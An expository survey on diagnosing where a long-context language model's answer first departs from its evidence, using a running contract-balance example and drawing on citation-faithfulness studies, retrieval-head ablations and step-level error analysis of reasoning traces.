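# Locating where a long-context language model's answer first loses its grounding in the evidence

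## Background: long inputs, reasoning traces and what it means to be grounded

A long-context language model can take in a long input, such as a case file, a book or a year of company accounts, and answer questions about it in one pass. The model may miss the relevant passage, miscopy a figure from it, reason badly, report something other than what it worked out, stop before finishing, or carry out the wrong action at the end. The user usually sees only the wrong answer, not which of these errors caused it. Locating the failure means finding the earliest statement, between the input and the reply, that the input does not support. Knowing where that statement occurs helps determine what is worth fixing. For example, a better way of finding passages will not help a model that found the right ones and then subtracted incorrectly.

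### Tokens, traces and labels

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, including its own output. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) counted 1.2 million tokens in 609 news articles with 4.6 million characters, so an English token averages a little under four characters. At that rate, a 400-page file with 2,500 characters per page holds a million characters, or about 260,000 tokens.

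One such file serves as a running example. It contains a contract with a price of 48,000, an amendment many pages later that raises the price to 52,000, and records of two payments, 13,000 and 9,500. The question is how much the customer still owes, and the correct answer is 52,000 − 22,500 = 29,500. The evidence consists of the passages from which the correct answer follows, here the amendment and the two payment records. The rest of the input is distractor text. Most of it is unrelated to the question, but some of it looks relevant, and the clause with the old price of 48,000 is the easiest to mistake for evidence.

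Many current models write out their reasoning, called the trace, before they answer. A reader can divide the trace into steps, such as "the price is 52,000", "the payments are 13,000 and 9,500", "together they come to 22,500" and "the balance is 29,500". The final answer is what the model then reports to the user. A model connected to other software can also produce a tool call, which is output that a surrounding program executes, such as a search, a file change or a payment order.

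A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. An attention head is a component within a layer that assigns weights to the earlier tokens and carries information from the heavily weighted ones into the current token's hidden state. This is how a figure on page 212 can affect the sentence the model is writing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the hidden states, such as whether the current step is correct.

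A whole-answer label marks an entire output as right or wrong, while a step-level label marks a single step of the trace. Whole-answer labels are easy to produce when the correct answer is already known. Step-level labels are better suited to finding an error, but they are scarce because a person or another program has to read the trace.

### Grounding and its first loss

The evidence is E, and the statements of the trace and the final answer are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, in order. A statement sᵢ is grounded if it follows from E together with any earlier grounded statements. The first loss of grounding is at the smallest i for which sᵢ is not grounded.

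"Follows from" has to cover arithmetic, and often some common knowledge too. Banerjee and colleagues adapted a test item in which a book extract contains a hidden line about Stuart having been vegan for years, and the model must name the character who cannot eat brandade. The answer depends on the outside fact that brandade contains fish. Whoever runs the test has to choose how much outside knowledge to allow. The contract file requires very little beyond subtraction and the rule that an amendment replaces the term it amends.

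A claim is grounded only if the evidence as a whole supports it. "The price is 48,000" repeats a sentence of the file word for word, but it is ungrounded because the amendment overrides that sentence. It would be grounded to say that the original contract set a price of 48,000. A correct inference can also give an ungrounded result. If a trace miscopies 52,000 as 25,000 and then computes 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500, the subtraction is correct, but the result is ungrounded because one of its inputs is. Grounding is first lost at the copying error. A trace can recover from such a loss. A model that starts from 48,000 may later find the amendment and correct the price, in which case the first loss does no lasting harm.

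Older work on groundedness used a simpler criterion. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024) counted each sentence of an answer as grounded if at least one document supported it, either in the prompt or among the closest matches in the training data. Even for Falcon 180B, the largest model in the study, about a quarter of the outputs that contained a correct answer were ungrounded. The models are now old and the prompts were short, so the figure is only of historical interest. The criterion also requires a single document to support the whole sentence, which is a greater limitation for long files. No single page of the contract file, for example, supports "29,500 is still owed". A definition meant for reasoning traces therefore has to let earlier grounded statements count as premises.

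### Six wrong outcomes from one file

The same question about the same file can fail in six ways.

| Failure | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence selection | The trace uses the original price: 48,000 − 22,500 | 25,500 |
| Intermediate copying | The trace turns 52,000 into 25,000 | 2,500 |
| Reasoning | The trace has the right figures and subtracts wrongly | 30,500 |
| Final answer | The trace reaches 29,500, but the reply gives the total already paid | 22,500 |
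| Truncation | The text breaks off before the balance appears | no figure |
| External action | The model derives 29,500, then orders payment of another amount, or sends no order | a wrong payment, or none |

With selection, copying and reasoning failures, the first loss of grounding occurs inside the trace. A trace that uses the old price or miscopies the new one loses its grounding at the step that states the price, while a trace that subtracts wrongly loses it only at the step that states the balance. In a final-answer failure, the whole trace is grounded and the loss occurs in the reported figure. If the output is truncated, every statement the model wrote may be grounded. This may also be true when an external action fails, as when the text is correct but the payment order is missing.

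A single label for the whole answer, including the action, marks all six outcomes as wrong without distinguishing between them. The figures in the table are also less useful for identifying the error than they appear. For example, a balance of 30,500 can come from a subtraction error, or from a correct subtraction after the trace miscopies the payment of 9,500 as 8,500. A later section applies a separate test to each of the six outcomes.

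### Support and reliance

So far, grounding has been a relation between texts, in which a statement follows from certain passages. Whether the model used those passages is a separate question. Support means that the evidence backs up the answer. Reliance means that the answer depends causally on the evidence, so removing or altering the evidence would change the answer. Either can occur without the other, as the price in the contract file shows.

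| | The evidence supports the answer | The evidence does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer relies on the evidence** | The model reads 52,000 in the amendment and reports 52,000 | The model reads the amendment but reports 25,000 |
| **The answer does not rely on the evidence** | The contract was public and in the training data, and the model reproduces 52,000 from memory | The model supplies a typical price for such work |

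The lower left cell is hard to detect because it doesn't show in the text of the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) built their definition of a faithful citation around this case in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. The cited document must be in the model's input, support the statement, and have had a causal effect on it. They call a citation post-rationalised when the document supports the statement but had no causal effect on it: the model produces an answer from memory and attaches a document that happens to agree. In separate work on the upper right cell, *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes claims that have a source but lose a critical qualifier or reverse direction in the answer. It grades them on a five-level scale because a plain supported-or-not judgement misses them.

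Other papers make the same distinction in different terms. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) call support "corroborative attribution" and influence on the output "contributive attribution". *ProvenAI* (2026) independently scores whether the answer is correct, whether the cited titles match the expected ones, and whether removing a source changes the answer or its citations.

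*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that input and output alone cannot show whether a model relied on a document, because the model can write the same sentence from the document or from memory. The paper therefore examines the attention heads and other internal components behind citing. Its argument holds for a single run, but comparing that run's output with the output from an altered input shows whether the altered detail mattered. Removing a passage is a less sensitive test than altering a detail in it. If another passage repeats the same detail, or the model can produce it from memory, the answer stays the same even though the model used the removed passage.

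### What citation studies show about the gap

Most measurements of this gap come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program selects a few passages and the model answers from them, usually with citations. These inputs are short, so the results apply to support and reliance in general, but only indirectly to 400-page files.

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, by planting text in its sources. The model first answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then appended a short phrase from its answer to a passage that did not support the claim, and ran the model again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but not cited in the first answer. The study did not include a control without the planted phrase.

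Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. They pasted four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary even though the Ledger article was still in the input. This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences across three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set drawn from other web pages.

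The control cannot explain the gap between 57% and these figures, because the control rate is zero for passages that the first answer left uncited. The two studies use different models, prompts and scoring. The control does matter for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. The new answer still cites the doctored passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, but these high rates can't be attributed to the planted phrase, because the rate without it is 100%.

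A citation that moves supports only limited conclusions. After the planting, the doctored passage does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check it by hand. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article and then attached the wrong citation number to the sentence.

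Testing whether the answer itself depends on the retrieved passages requires changing a fact in them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a number, most often a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They counted a claim as coming from the passages if the model switched to the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. By this measure, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% at half a billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion, the largest size they tried. The four models that cited regularly still attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory.

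These rates depend on the size of the edit. With Qwen2.5-7B, shifting a date by two to five years gave 4.6%, and shifting it by more than a century gave 16.3%, presumably because the model is less likely to follow an absurd date. In about a quarter of its records, the larger Qwen model unexpectedly reported the false number, stated the one it held in memory, and said that the source looked wrong. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them, so showing that a model can answer from memory does not establish that it did.

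Abbas and colleagues checked support automatically, using classifiers that judge whether one text follows from another. The classifiers did no better than chance at telling apart claims made from memory and claims based on the passages. On unedited passages, a correct answer from memory passes any support check by definition. On edited passages, the remembered number was no longer in the text, so the failure there was a flaw in the classifiers, which should have detected the mismatch.

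Citations can also fail when the answer is sound and the model probably did use the evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych therefore separate response failure, where no combination of the documents supports the answer, from citation failure, where the answer is valid but the cited evidence is incomplete. In the contract file, a reply of 25,500 is a response failure whatever it cites. A reply of 29,500 that cites the amendment but omits the payment records is a citation failure. They tested 18 models with about 20 documents per question and, to keep the two failures apart, scored citations only on questions that a model had answered correctly.

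All but the smallest models nearly always cited the right document when it held the whole answer, but every model left some out when the answer required a chain of documents. On the chain questions each model answered correctly in one dataset, GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the comparison, cited 87% of the evidence and Llama-3.1-8B cited 54%. The models mostly found the document that contained the answer verbatim and omitted those earlier in the chain. For example, if the answer is a balance, they might omit an amendment that sets the price several steps earlier.

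Banerjee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in much longer inputs, of up to a million characters. They placed two relevant sentences in each text and asked models for an answer and the numbers of the lines it was based on. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited both sentences at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main sentence in 65% of cases and the secondary one in 21%. However, the secondary sentence agreed with general knowledge, so a model that had already learned the fact in training could answer without using the sentence, and would then be correct not to cite it.

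### What length does to answers and citations

Citation quality tends to fall faster than correctness as inputs grow longer. *MMLongCite* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, made up mostly of page images, photographs and video frames. The difference was substantial on nearly all tasks. Open models declined most steeply when they had to pick out single photographs, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed almost flat on every task. Performance on video questions also held up well, perhaps because neighbouring frames repeat one another.

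Part of that decline may come from labelling errors, since a model can use the right image and still write down the wrong number. A longer input has more numbered items to choose between, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the steep fall on photographs to this larger pool of candidates. The result also comes from images and video, so it would need to be tested on text files before being applied to them.

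In plain text, length by itself does not necessarily hurt a strong model when the evidence stands out. Banerjee and colleagues used an artificial task in which two facts were hidden among unrelated one-sentence facts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly at every length up to a million characters. But *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant text lowered accuracy markedly on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, and much less on SQuAD, where one passage is enough. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell even when the model had retrieved the relevant information perfectly. A wrong answer from a long file is therefore weak evidence that the model missed the relevant passage, and a separate test is needed to establish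 whether it did.

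## Evidence selection: did the model find and use the right passage?

Evidence selection fails when the input contains a passage the answer needs, but the model doesn't use it for the statement that depends on it. In the contract file, this happens when the trace gives the price as 48,000 even though the input includes the amendment.

The model can write the same wrong price for several reasons. It may not have attended to the amendment, which in practice means that the amendment contributed almost nothing to the hidden states from which the model wrote the price, since attention weights are rarely exactly zero. It may have encoded the amendment, so that its hidden states carry the new price or its location in the file, but still have written the old price. Or it may have answered from memory without using the file. An answer from memory can also be correct, so checking the answer for errors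 won't always reveal that the model didn't rely on the file.

Changing the amended price in the file tests whether the model's answer depends on that figure. Removing the whole file tests whether the model can answer from memory, because a model that still gives the same price did not need the file. Neither edit shows whether the model failed to read the amendment or encoded it but did not use it, and finding that out requires access to the model's internals.

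Some distractors, such as the clause with the old price, make selection harder than others do. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that accuracy falls and reasoning gets longer as distractors become more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the paper attributes the extra reasoning to models mistaking similar passages for useful ones.

### Four versions of the same question

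Accuracy on the full input mixes all of these cases together. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, separates some of them by asking each question under four conditions: with no evidence, with the full input, with a few passages chosen by a search program, and with the oracle evidence alone. The model, instructions and scoring stay the same. Xia then computes how much of the benefit of the oracle evidence survives in condition c, which is either the full input or the retrieved passages:

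(S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

Here S_c is the score in that condition, S_no is the score without evidence, and S_oracle is the score with the oracle evidence. A value near 1 means the model did almost as well as with the evidence alone, and a value near 0 means the input barely helped.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly from the full input and 90% from the oracle evidence. With only prior knowledge and no evidence, the first answers 10% correctly and the second 50%. The ratio is (60 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.63 for the first model and (60 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.25 for the second. The full input raised the first model's accuracy by 50 points and the second's by only 10.

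The denominator must be positive, because otherwise the evidence gives no advantage to recover. A zero denominator makes the ratio undefined, and a negative one can make a loss look like a gain. In ten groups of questions from one dataset, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.742 without evidence, 0.729 with the full input and 0.703 with the oracle evidence. Both inputs lowered the score, yet the formula would return −0.013/−0.039, or about 0.33. Xia excludes such groups from the ratio and reports how many there are. In this dataset, they made up 9 or 10 of the 38 groups for each of the three main models. All of the excluded groups contained questions that compare two things, and such questions often name the possible answers.

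The study tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Each model answered 200 synthetic questions with inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, 200 questions from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The last two sets require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Across four conditions and five models, this gives 18,000 predictions. The search program matched words and returned three chunks of text. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the range across the five models.

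| Questions | No evidence | Full input | Retrieved passages | Oracle evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.00–0.02 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 0.24–0.35 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.76–0.83 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.19–0.31 | 0.47–0.63 | 0.36–0.41 | 0.73–0.80 |

The models could answer the synthetic questions from the evidence alone, but did much worse when the same evidence was in a long input. On the Wikipedia questions, they did better with the full input than with the retrieved passages. The search program caused much of this shortfall because it often left out part of the evidence, so the model never received it. Two stronger searches, which returned sixteen chunks each, narrowed the gap between retrieved passages and full input. For Gemma3-12B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the search that matched only by meaning almost closed it, with ratios of 0.36 for the retrieved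 passages and 0.37 for the full input. Scores on that dataset were 0.80 or below even with the oracle evidence, so part of the shortfall there has a cause other than selection.

The ratio describes a model under a given condition and can't be used to diagnose a single wrong answer. Xia tried using automatic rules to label each failure as a failure of localisation, selection, integration or conversion into an answer. Human raters agreed moderately with each other but much less with the rules, so Xia uses the labels only for rough totals. The scores also don't measure the computation inside the model.

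This comparison has two limits as a test of selection. Oracle evidence removes the competing passages but also shortens the input, and *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reported that length can lower performance even when the model has found the right information. An answer that becomes correct with oracle evidence may therefore have failed for reasons other than a missed passage. Padding the evidence with neutral text to the original length would help to separate the effect of length from that of competing passages. The no-evidence score shows only what a model can answer from memory, not whether it does so when given a passage, and the model that Abbas and colleagues checked for this usually followed the passage.

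### How length and position change the result

Xia also varied length and position directly, using 3,200 synthetic questions with evidence at ten depths. With the full input, Qwen2.5-14B had a ratio of 0.999 at 4,000 tokens, 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B had ratios of 0.150 and 0.157 at 32,000 tokens. At that length, both Qwen models scored 1.000 when the evidence was in the last tenth of the input, between 0.4 and 0.5 when it was in the tenth before that, and at most 0.055 when it was anywhere earlier.

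These figures indicate a severe selection failure only if the models received the full inputs. If the amendment never reached the model, its absence from the answer is not a selection failure. From 8,000 tokens upwards, the ratio roughly halves each time the length doubles, so the ratio times the length stays close to 5,000 tokens. A model that received only the last 5,000 tokens of each input would produce the same curve and much the same position profile. Serving software can cut an input to fit its settings, and Xia kept 32,000-token inputs out of the main comparison because of that risk. However, the settings allowed for 32,768 tokens, so the models may have received everything and neglected all but the most recent text. Logging how many tokens reached each model would show which explanation is right.

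Researchers can also remove evidence by accident when they build a test, because a common way to shorten a long prompt is to cut text from the middle, whatever it contains. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) instead identifies a smallest part of the input that is sufficient for the answer and cuts only from the rest. This doesn't work for tasks such as adding up every item in a list, where nothing is a distractor. For those tasks, the paper recalculates the correct answer from the items that remain.

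The best-known position effect, "lost in the middle", is the finding that models use evidence at the beginning and end of an input better than evidence in between. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) points out that later studies have not consistently reproduced it. One reason may be that position effects change as inputs approach the limit of the context window. Xia's longest inputs nearly filled the configured window and showed a different pattern, with evidence at the very beginning faring as badly as evidence in the middle.

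The older pattern does appear in some current models. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, along with Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of options. All three were least accurate when the evidence lay near the middle of the input. They also became less accurate as the input got longer, although the tests that controlled length went only to 16,000 tokens. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, Jev scored 93.5% on examples of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000. The longer examples contain different questions, so some of that drop may come from harder questions.

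The effect of length also depends on how closely the question resembles the evidence. Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, tested small open models on two benchmarks, NoLiMa and RULER. In NoLiMa, the question shares few words with the sentence that answers it. RULER's QA-1 task asks ordinary questions that need only one passage to answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

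| Model and task | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 69.8 |

Qwen3-4B averaged 99.6% at finding an exact key among many similar ones, over the same lengths as QA-1. A near-perfect score on exact lookup is therefore weak evidence that a model will connect "the balance due" with an amendment that doesn't contain those words. The near-perfect scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash in Banerjee and colleagues' test are also weak evidence of this, because the two facts stood out from the text around them.

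Accuracy can also drop on a long input because the model's reasoning fails. In *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim gave eight frontier reasoning models logic problems that required up to 22 levels of deduction and up to 62,000 tokens of context. Every model's accuracy fell to chance as the deductions became deeper. A wrong answer on such a problem therefore does not show that the model overlooked a premise.

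### Unused premises, failed inference and biased answers

A model that leans towards "no" can get a yes/no question wrong even when it has used the premises. Sainath, in *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, measures this lean with matched-prior subtraction. A control prompt keeps the format, length and distractor text of the original but removes the content of the evidence. The model's preference on the control prompt is its prior for that layout, and subtracting this from its preference on the original prompt leaves the effect of the evidence.

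Suppose that a positive score means "yes", a negative score means "no", and the correct answer is "yes". The model scores −3 on the control prompt and −1 on the real one. It answers "no" both times, but the premises raised its score by 2 points, so it did use them. The error lies in the readout, the final choice between the two words. If the model had scored −3 both times, the premises would have had no effect on the decision. If a model receives only the premises and still answers wrongly after a correction for its lean, it probably failed at composition, meaning that it did not combine the premises into a valid inference.

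Sainath applied the method to three open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2 families. In a test with premises hidden in a long text, the evidence had almost no effect on the decision in early layers, and its influence rose sharply only in late ones. On synthetic problems that combine several premises, many apparent failures with oracle evidence were biased readouts. A simple correction to the decision rule raised accuracy to 83–93% on several types of inference.

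A biased readout can also distort Xia's ratio by lowering the oracle score, which shrinks the denominator and makes the oracle evidence look less useful than it is. A single correction for the whole test would not fix this, because Sainath found that the size of the bias depended on whether the evidence came at the front, in the middle, at the end or in scattered pieces.

### The attention heads that carry evidence

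Much of the work on which model components bring evidence from the input into the answer concerns retrieval heads, a small set of attention heads that carry information from distant passages. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) describes the standard way to find them, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers hide a sentence containing the answer, called the needle, in a long text and let the model reply. A head's score increases when the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same token that the model writes next. *Reading Citations from Attention* summarises Wu and colleagues' finding that removing the highest-scoring heads substantially hurts recall from long inputs.

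The criterion works for copying. If the amendment contains "52,000" and the model writes "52,000", a head that attends to the figure can count. But many answers share no words with their evidence. A text might mention that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who lives in France. A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" could help the model write "Yuki", but it would not count under the criterion because the attended and written tokens differ.

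Logit-Contribution Scoring, the method of Gema and colleagues, looks at what a head writes as well as where it reads. A head transforms the information it carries over before adding it to the current token's hidden state. The contribution from input position j is:

φ_j = α_j · u·(W v_j)

Here α_j is the attention weight on that position, v_j is the information the head takes from it, and W is the transformation the head applies. The vector u is the direction in the hidden state that raises the score of the correct answer token. Gema and colleagues sum φ over the needle and subtract the contribution from the rest of the text, scaled to the same length. A head scores highly if it uses information from the needle to move the model towards the correct answer.

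They checked the method by ablation, which means disabling selected heads and testing the model again. To disable a head, they replaced its query, the vector that determines where it attends, with an average, so the head no longer responded to the current question. Without ablation, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on 800 NoLiMa questions, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. Disabling the method's top 5 heads lowered the score to 0.321, and disabling its top 50 lowered it to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 heads from the copying test lowered it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

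Disabling heads that push towards the correct answer is bound to make that answer less likely, so the test could be circular. To check this, Gema and colleagues disabled other heads that also pushed strongly towards the correct answer but drew on text outside the needle. Scores stayed near the baseline, as did accuracy on simple arithmetic and on factual questions that the model answers from memory. The result on factual questions suggests that the model uses largely different heads to answer from memory than to answer from the text.

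The effect carries over to other tasks, though less evenly. Disabling the same 50 heads cut Qwen3-8B's score from 55% to 8% on MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from several paragraphs, and from 62% to 20% on BABILong, where the model tracks objects through a story. Across six models and these two benchmarks, Logit-Contribution Scoring found the most damaging heads in 6 of 12 comparisons. On MuSiQue, disabling heads from the copying test did more damage to the Gemma-3 and OLMo models, perhaps because the task requires copying as well as interpretation.

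The method has practical limits for locating a failure. It requires the correct answer and the position of the evidence, and it selects heads using questions the model answered correctly. Gema and colleagues also identified the heads on texts of only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Ablation shows that a group of heads is necessary for answering from the text in general, but not that those heads caused a particular wrong answer about a 400-page file.

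### From attention to actual use

A simpler measure is evidence attention mass, the share of a head's attention that falls on the evidence while the model writes a statement. *Reading Citations from Attention* computes it for a single head and uses it to produce citations. The method averages the head's attention over the tokens of a clause and scales the weights over the document so that they add up to 1. It then sums the weights inside each source sentence. If the amendment receives 0.6 of the attention while the model writes the price, the method cites the amendment. If the attention is spread thinly over many sentences, the method cites nothing.

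The paper reports citation F1 scores of 82.7 to 86.4 out of 100 on long-document questions, higher than models scored when they wrote their own citations. GPT-4o judged those citations by whether the cited text supported the claim, so the scores don't measure whether the answer relied on that text.

An illustration by Gema and colleagues shows that a head's attention to a token can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing that favours "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 but pushes strongly towards the name. Ranking the heads by attention mass therefore puts them in the wrong order. A large push does not prove use either, because later components can cancel it. Only an intervention, such as disabling the head or changing the passage, shows whether the answer depended on that head or passage.

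Yuan, Xu and colleagues (*LONGCRAFTER*, 2026) trained two models on answers that quote the evidence for each step. They report that the models then scored better on long documents, concentrated more of their attention on the documents that hold the evidence, and were less sensitive to where those documents appeared. The change in attention may have caused the better answers, or the training may have produced the two separately.

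Researchers had a phrase for the encoded but unused case before most of these tools existed. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) called it "know but don't tell". Its probes could read from the hidden states where the relevant information lay in the input, yet the models often failed to use that information in their answers. The result belongs to an earlier generation of models, and it has a general weakness. A probe shows that the information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model's later layers can make use of it. (A model may also carry the right value as far as the answer and still report another, which is a final-answer error.)

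Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested whether using the information improves the model's answers. They chose a few heads that ranked annotated evidence well on separate examples and used those heads to rank the sentences of each new input. Without changing the text, they then altered the model's position signals so that the top-ranked sentences counted as closer to the question. Averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa rose from 28.5% to 46.1%. It reached 47.3% when they used the true evidence positions instead of the heads' ranking.

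Some of the model's heads had therefore located the evidence in many cases where the unaltered model answered wrongly. This supports the idea that a model can encode evidence without using it, at least on this benchmark. At 32,000 tokens, the heads' ranking scored 5.7 points lower than the true positions, compared with at most 2 points lower at shorter lengths, so finding the evidence had become harder. More than half of the answers stayed wrong even with the true positions, and neither better ranking nor closer positions would fix those failures.

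When a question needs several passages, a passage may matter at one stage and not at another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) examines MuSiQue questions that take two reasoning steps. It removes each supporting passage in turn, and separately measures each passage's direct effect when the model chooses its answer, with matched distractor positions as the control. In the contract file, the payment records could matter greatly when the model adds up the payments in its trace but have little direct effect when it writes the balance. Low attention to them at the end would not indicate a selection failure, because the trace already contains their total.

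## Intermediate copying: did the passage reach the reasoning unchanged?

In a copying failure, the model takes a name, number or phrase from the right source but miscopies it in a reasoning step. The source can be a passage of the input or an earlier step of the trace. For example, a model can find the amendment and still write 25,000 where the amendment has 52,000.

Several other errors look much like copying errors. An exact copy of the old price is a selection failure, and a wrong subtraction from correctly copied figures is a reasoning failure. A paraphrase can also drop a condition. Suppose the amendment raised the price to 52,000 only for deliveries after June, and the trace reads "the price is 52,000". The figure matches its source, but the amendment doesn't support the unconditional statement, so the error is an invalid inference rather than a bad copy.

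It also matters whether the model copied from the input or from an earlier step. If a long trace states the price correctly at first and wrongly forty steps later, the model found and read the amendment, and the error arose within the trace.

### Errors over many short steps

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, located the first wrong token in traces that repeat a simple operation many times. Their seven tasks have short inputs, so they test how well a model carries information through many steps, not how well it finds information in a long document. Worked examples in the prompt gave the traces a common layout, with a known position for each name, digit and running total. This let the researchers sort each task's errors by position into a handful of types.

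In the coin task, for example, the input lists actions such as "Then Ethan flips", and the trace repeats each action and updates the coin. The trace can give the wrong person or action, carry over the wrong side of the coin, update it wrongly, skip or add steps, or give the wrong final state. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on long versions of the tasks. The last column is the share of all errors that belong to the named types.

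| Task | Accuracy | Most common errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a coin through 50 actions | 46.2% | Wrong name recalled | 78.6% |
| Multiply a 3-digit by a 6-digit number | 40.0% | Wrong digit used, result shifted wrongly | 96.3% |
| Join the last letters of 10 words | 2.0% | Letters joined wrongly | 52.1% |
| Track 30 moves between folders | 53.0% | Wrong move recalled, depth miscalculated | 56.4% |
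| Add and subtract 50 numbers | 41.0% | Wrong operation recalled | 76.3% |
| Count objects in a list of 30 | 52.0% | Wrong name recalled | 96.2% |
| Count students at work at a given time, from 20 timetables | 1.5% | Wrong time recalled, condition misjudged | 100% |

Li and colleagues mostly use "recall" for taking an item from the input and "copy" for repeating something already in the trace. Recall errors were among the most common in five of the seven tasks, while copying from an earlier step was rarely the main problem. In the multiplication task, wrongly repeated digits and partial results made up at most 3.7% of errors. Llama-3-8B was an exception on the coin task, where 72.4% of its errors were a wrong final state in the closing sentence, although this type of error is close to a final-answer error.

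Some recall errors are selection failures. If the model writes "Alexander" in its trace where the list has "Matthew", and "Alexander" appears a few lines further down, the model has accurately copied the wrong line. Skipping a digit in a multiplication is similar. Separating selection failures from other recall errors would require finding where each wrong item came from.

Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, mainly because the most common errors became more frequent. This could happen even if copying were no harder in a long trace than in a short one. A step that succeeds 98.5% of the time succeeds 50 times in a row only 47% of the time, which is close to the result for the coin task. Li and colleagues hypothesize that longer problems also make the individual steps harder.

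The newer Qwen3-8B solved 98.8% of the 50-step coin problems but only 25.3% of the longest multiplications, where the same two error types made up 96.6% of its failures.

### Heads that spoil a copy and heads that preserve it

To explain the wrong names, Li and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-7B's attention heads at the tokens where the errors occurred. They used the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. In failed cases, two late heads that write the answer scored both names highly, with an average rank of 2.47 for the wrong name and 4.33 for the right one. The right name had therefore reached the late layers, where the wrong one outscored it. The logit lens can misread intermediate layers, but the researchers also intervened on the model.

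They switched off one head at a time by setting its output to zero. Some heads, mostly in earlier layers, favoured the wrong token. Switching off any one of four such heads raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6, though this was measured on only ten failed cases. In a larger sample from the coin and multiplication tasks, switching off a single head still corrected many errors and largely preserved predictions that were already right.

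Li and colleagues then built a method that makes such corrections while the model is writing. When the model is unusually uncertain about the next token, a small classifier picks three heads, and the method switches off each in turn and takes a majority vote on the token. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across the seven tasks from 41.7% to 48.5%, or to 61.3% when the researchers supplied the true positions of the errors. On the coin task, where wrong names are the main error, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.4%, or to 81.2% with the true positions.

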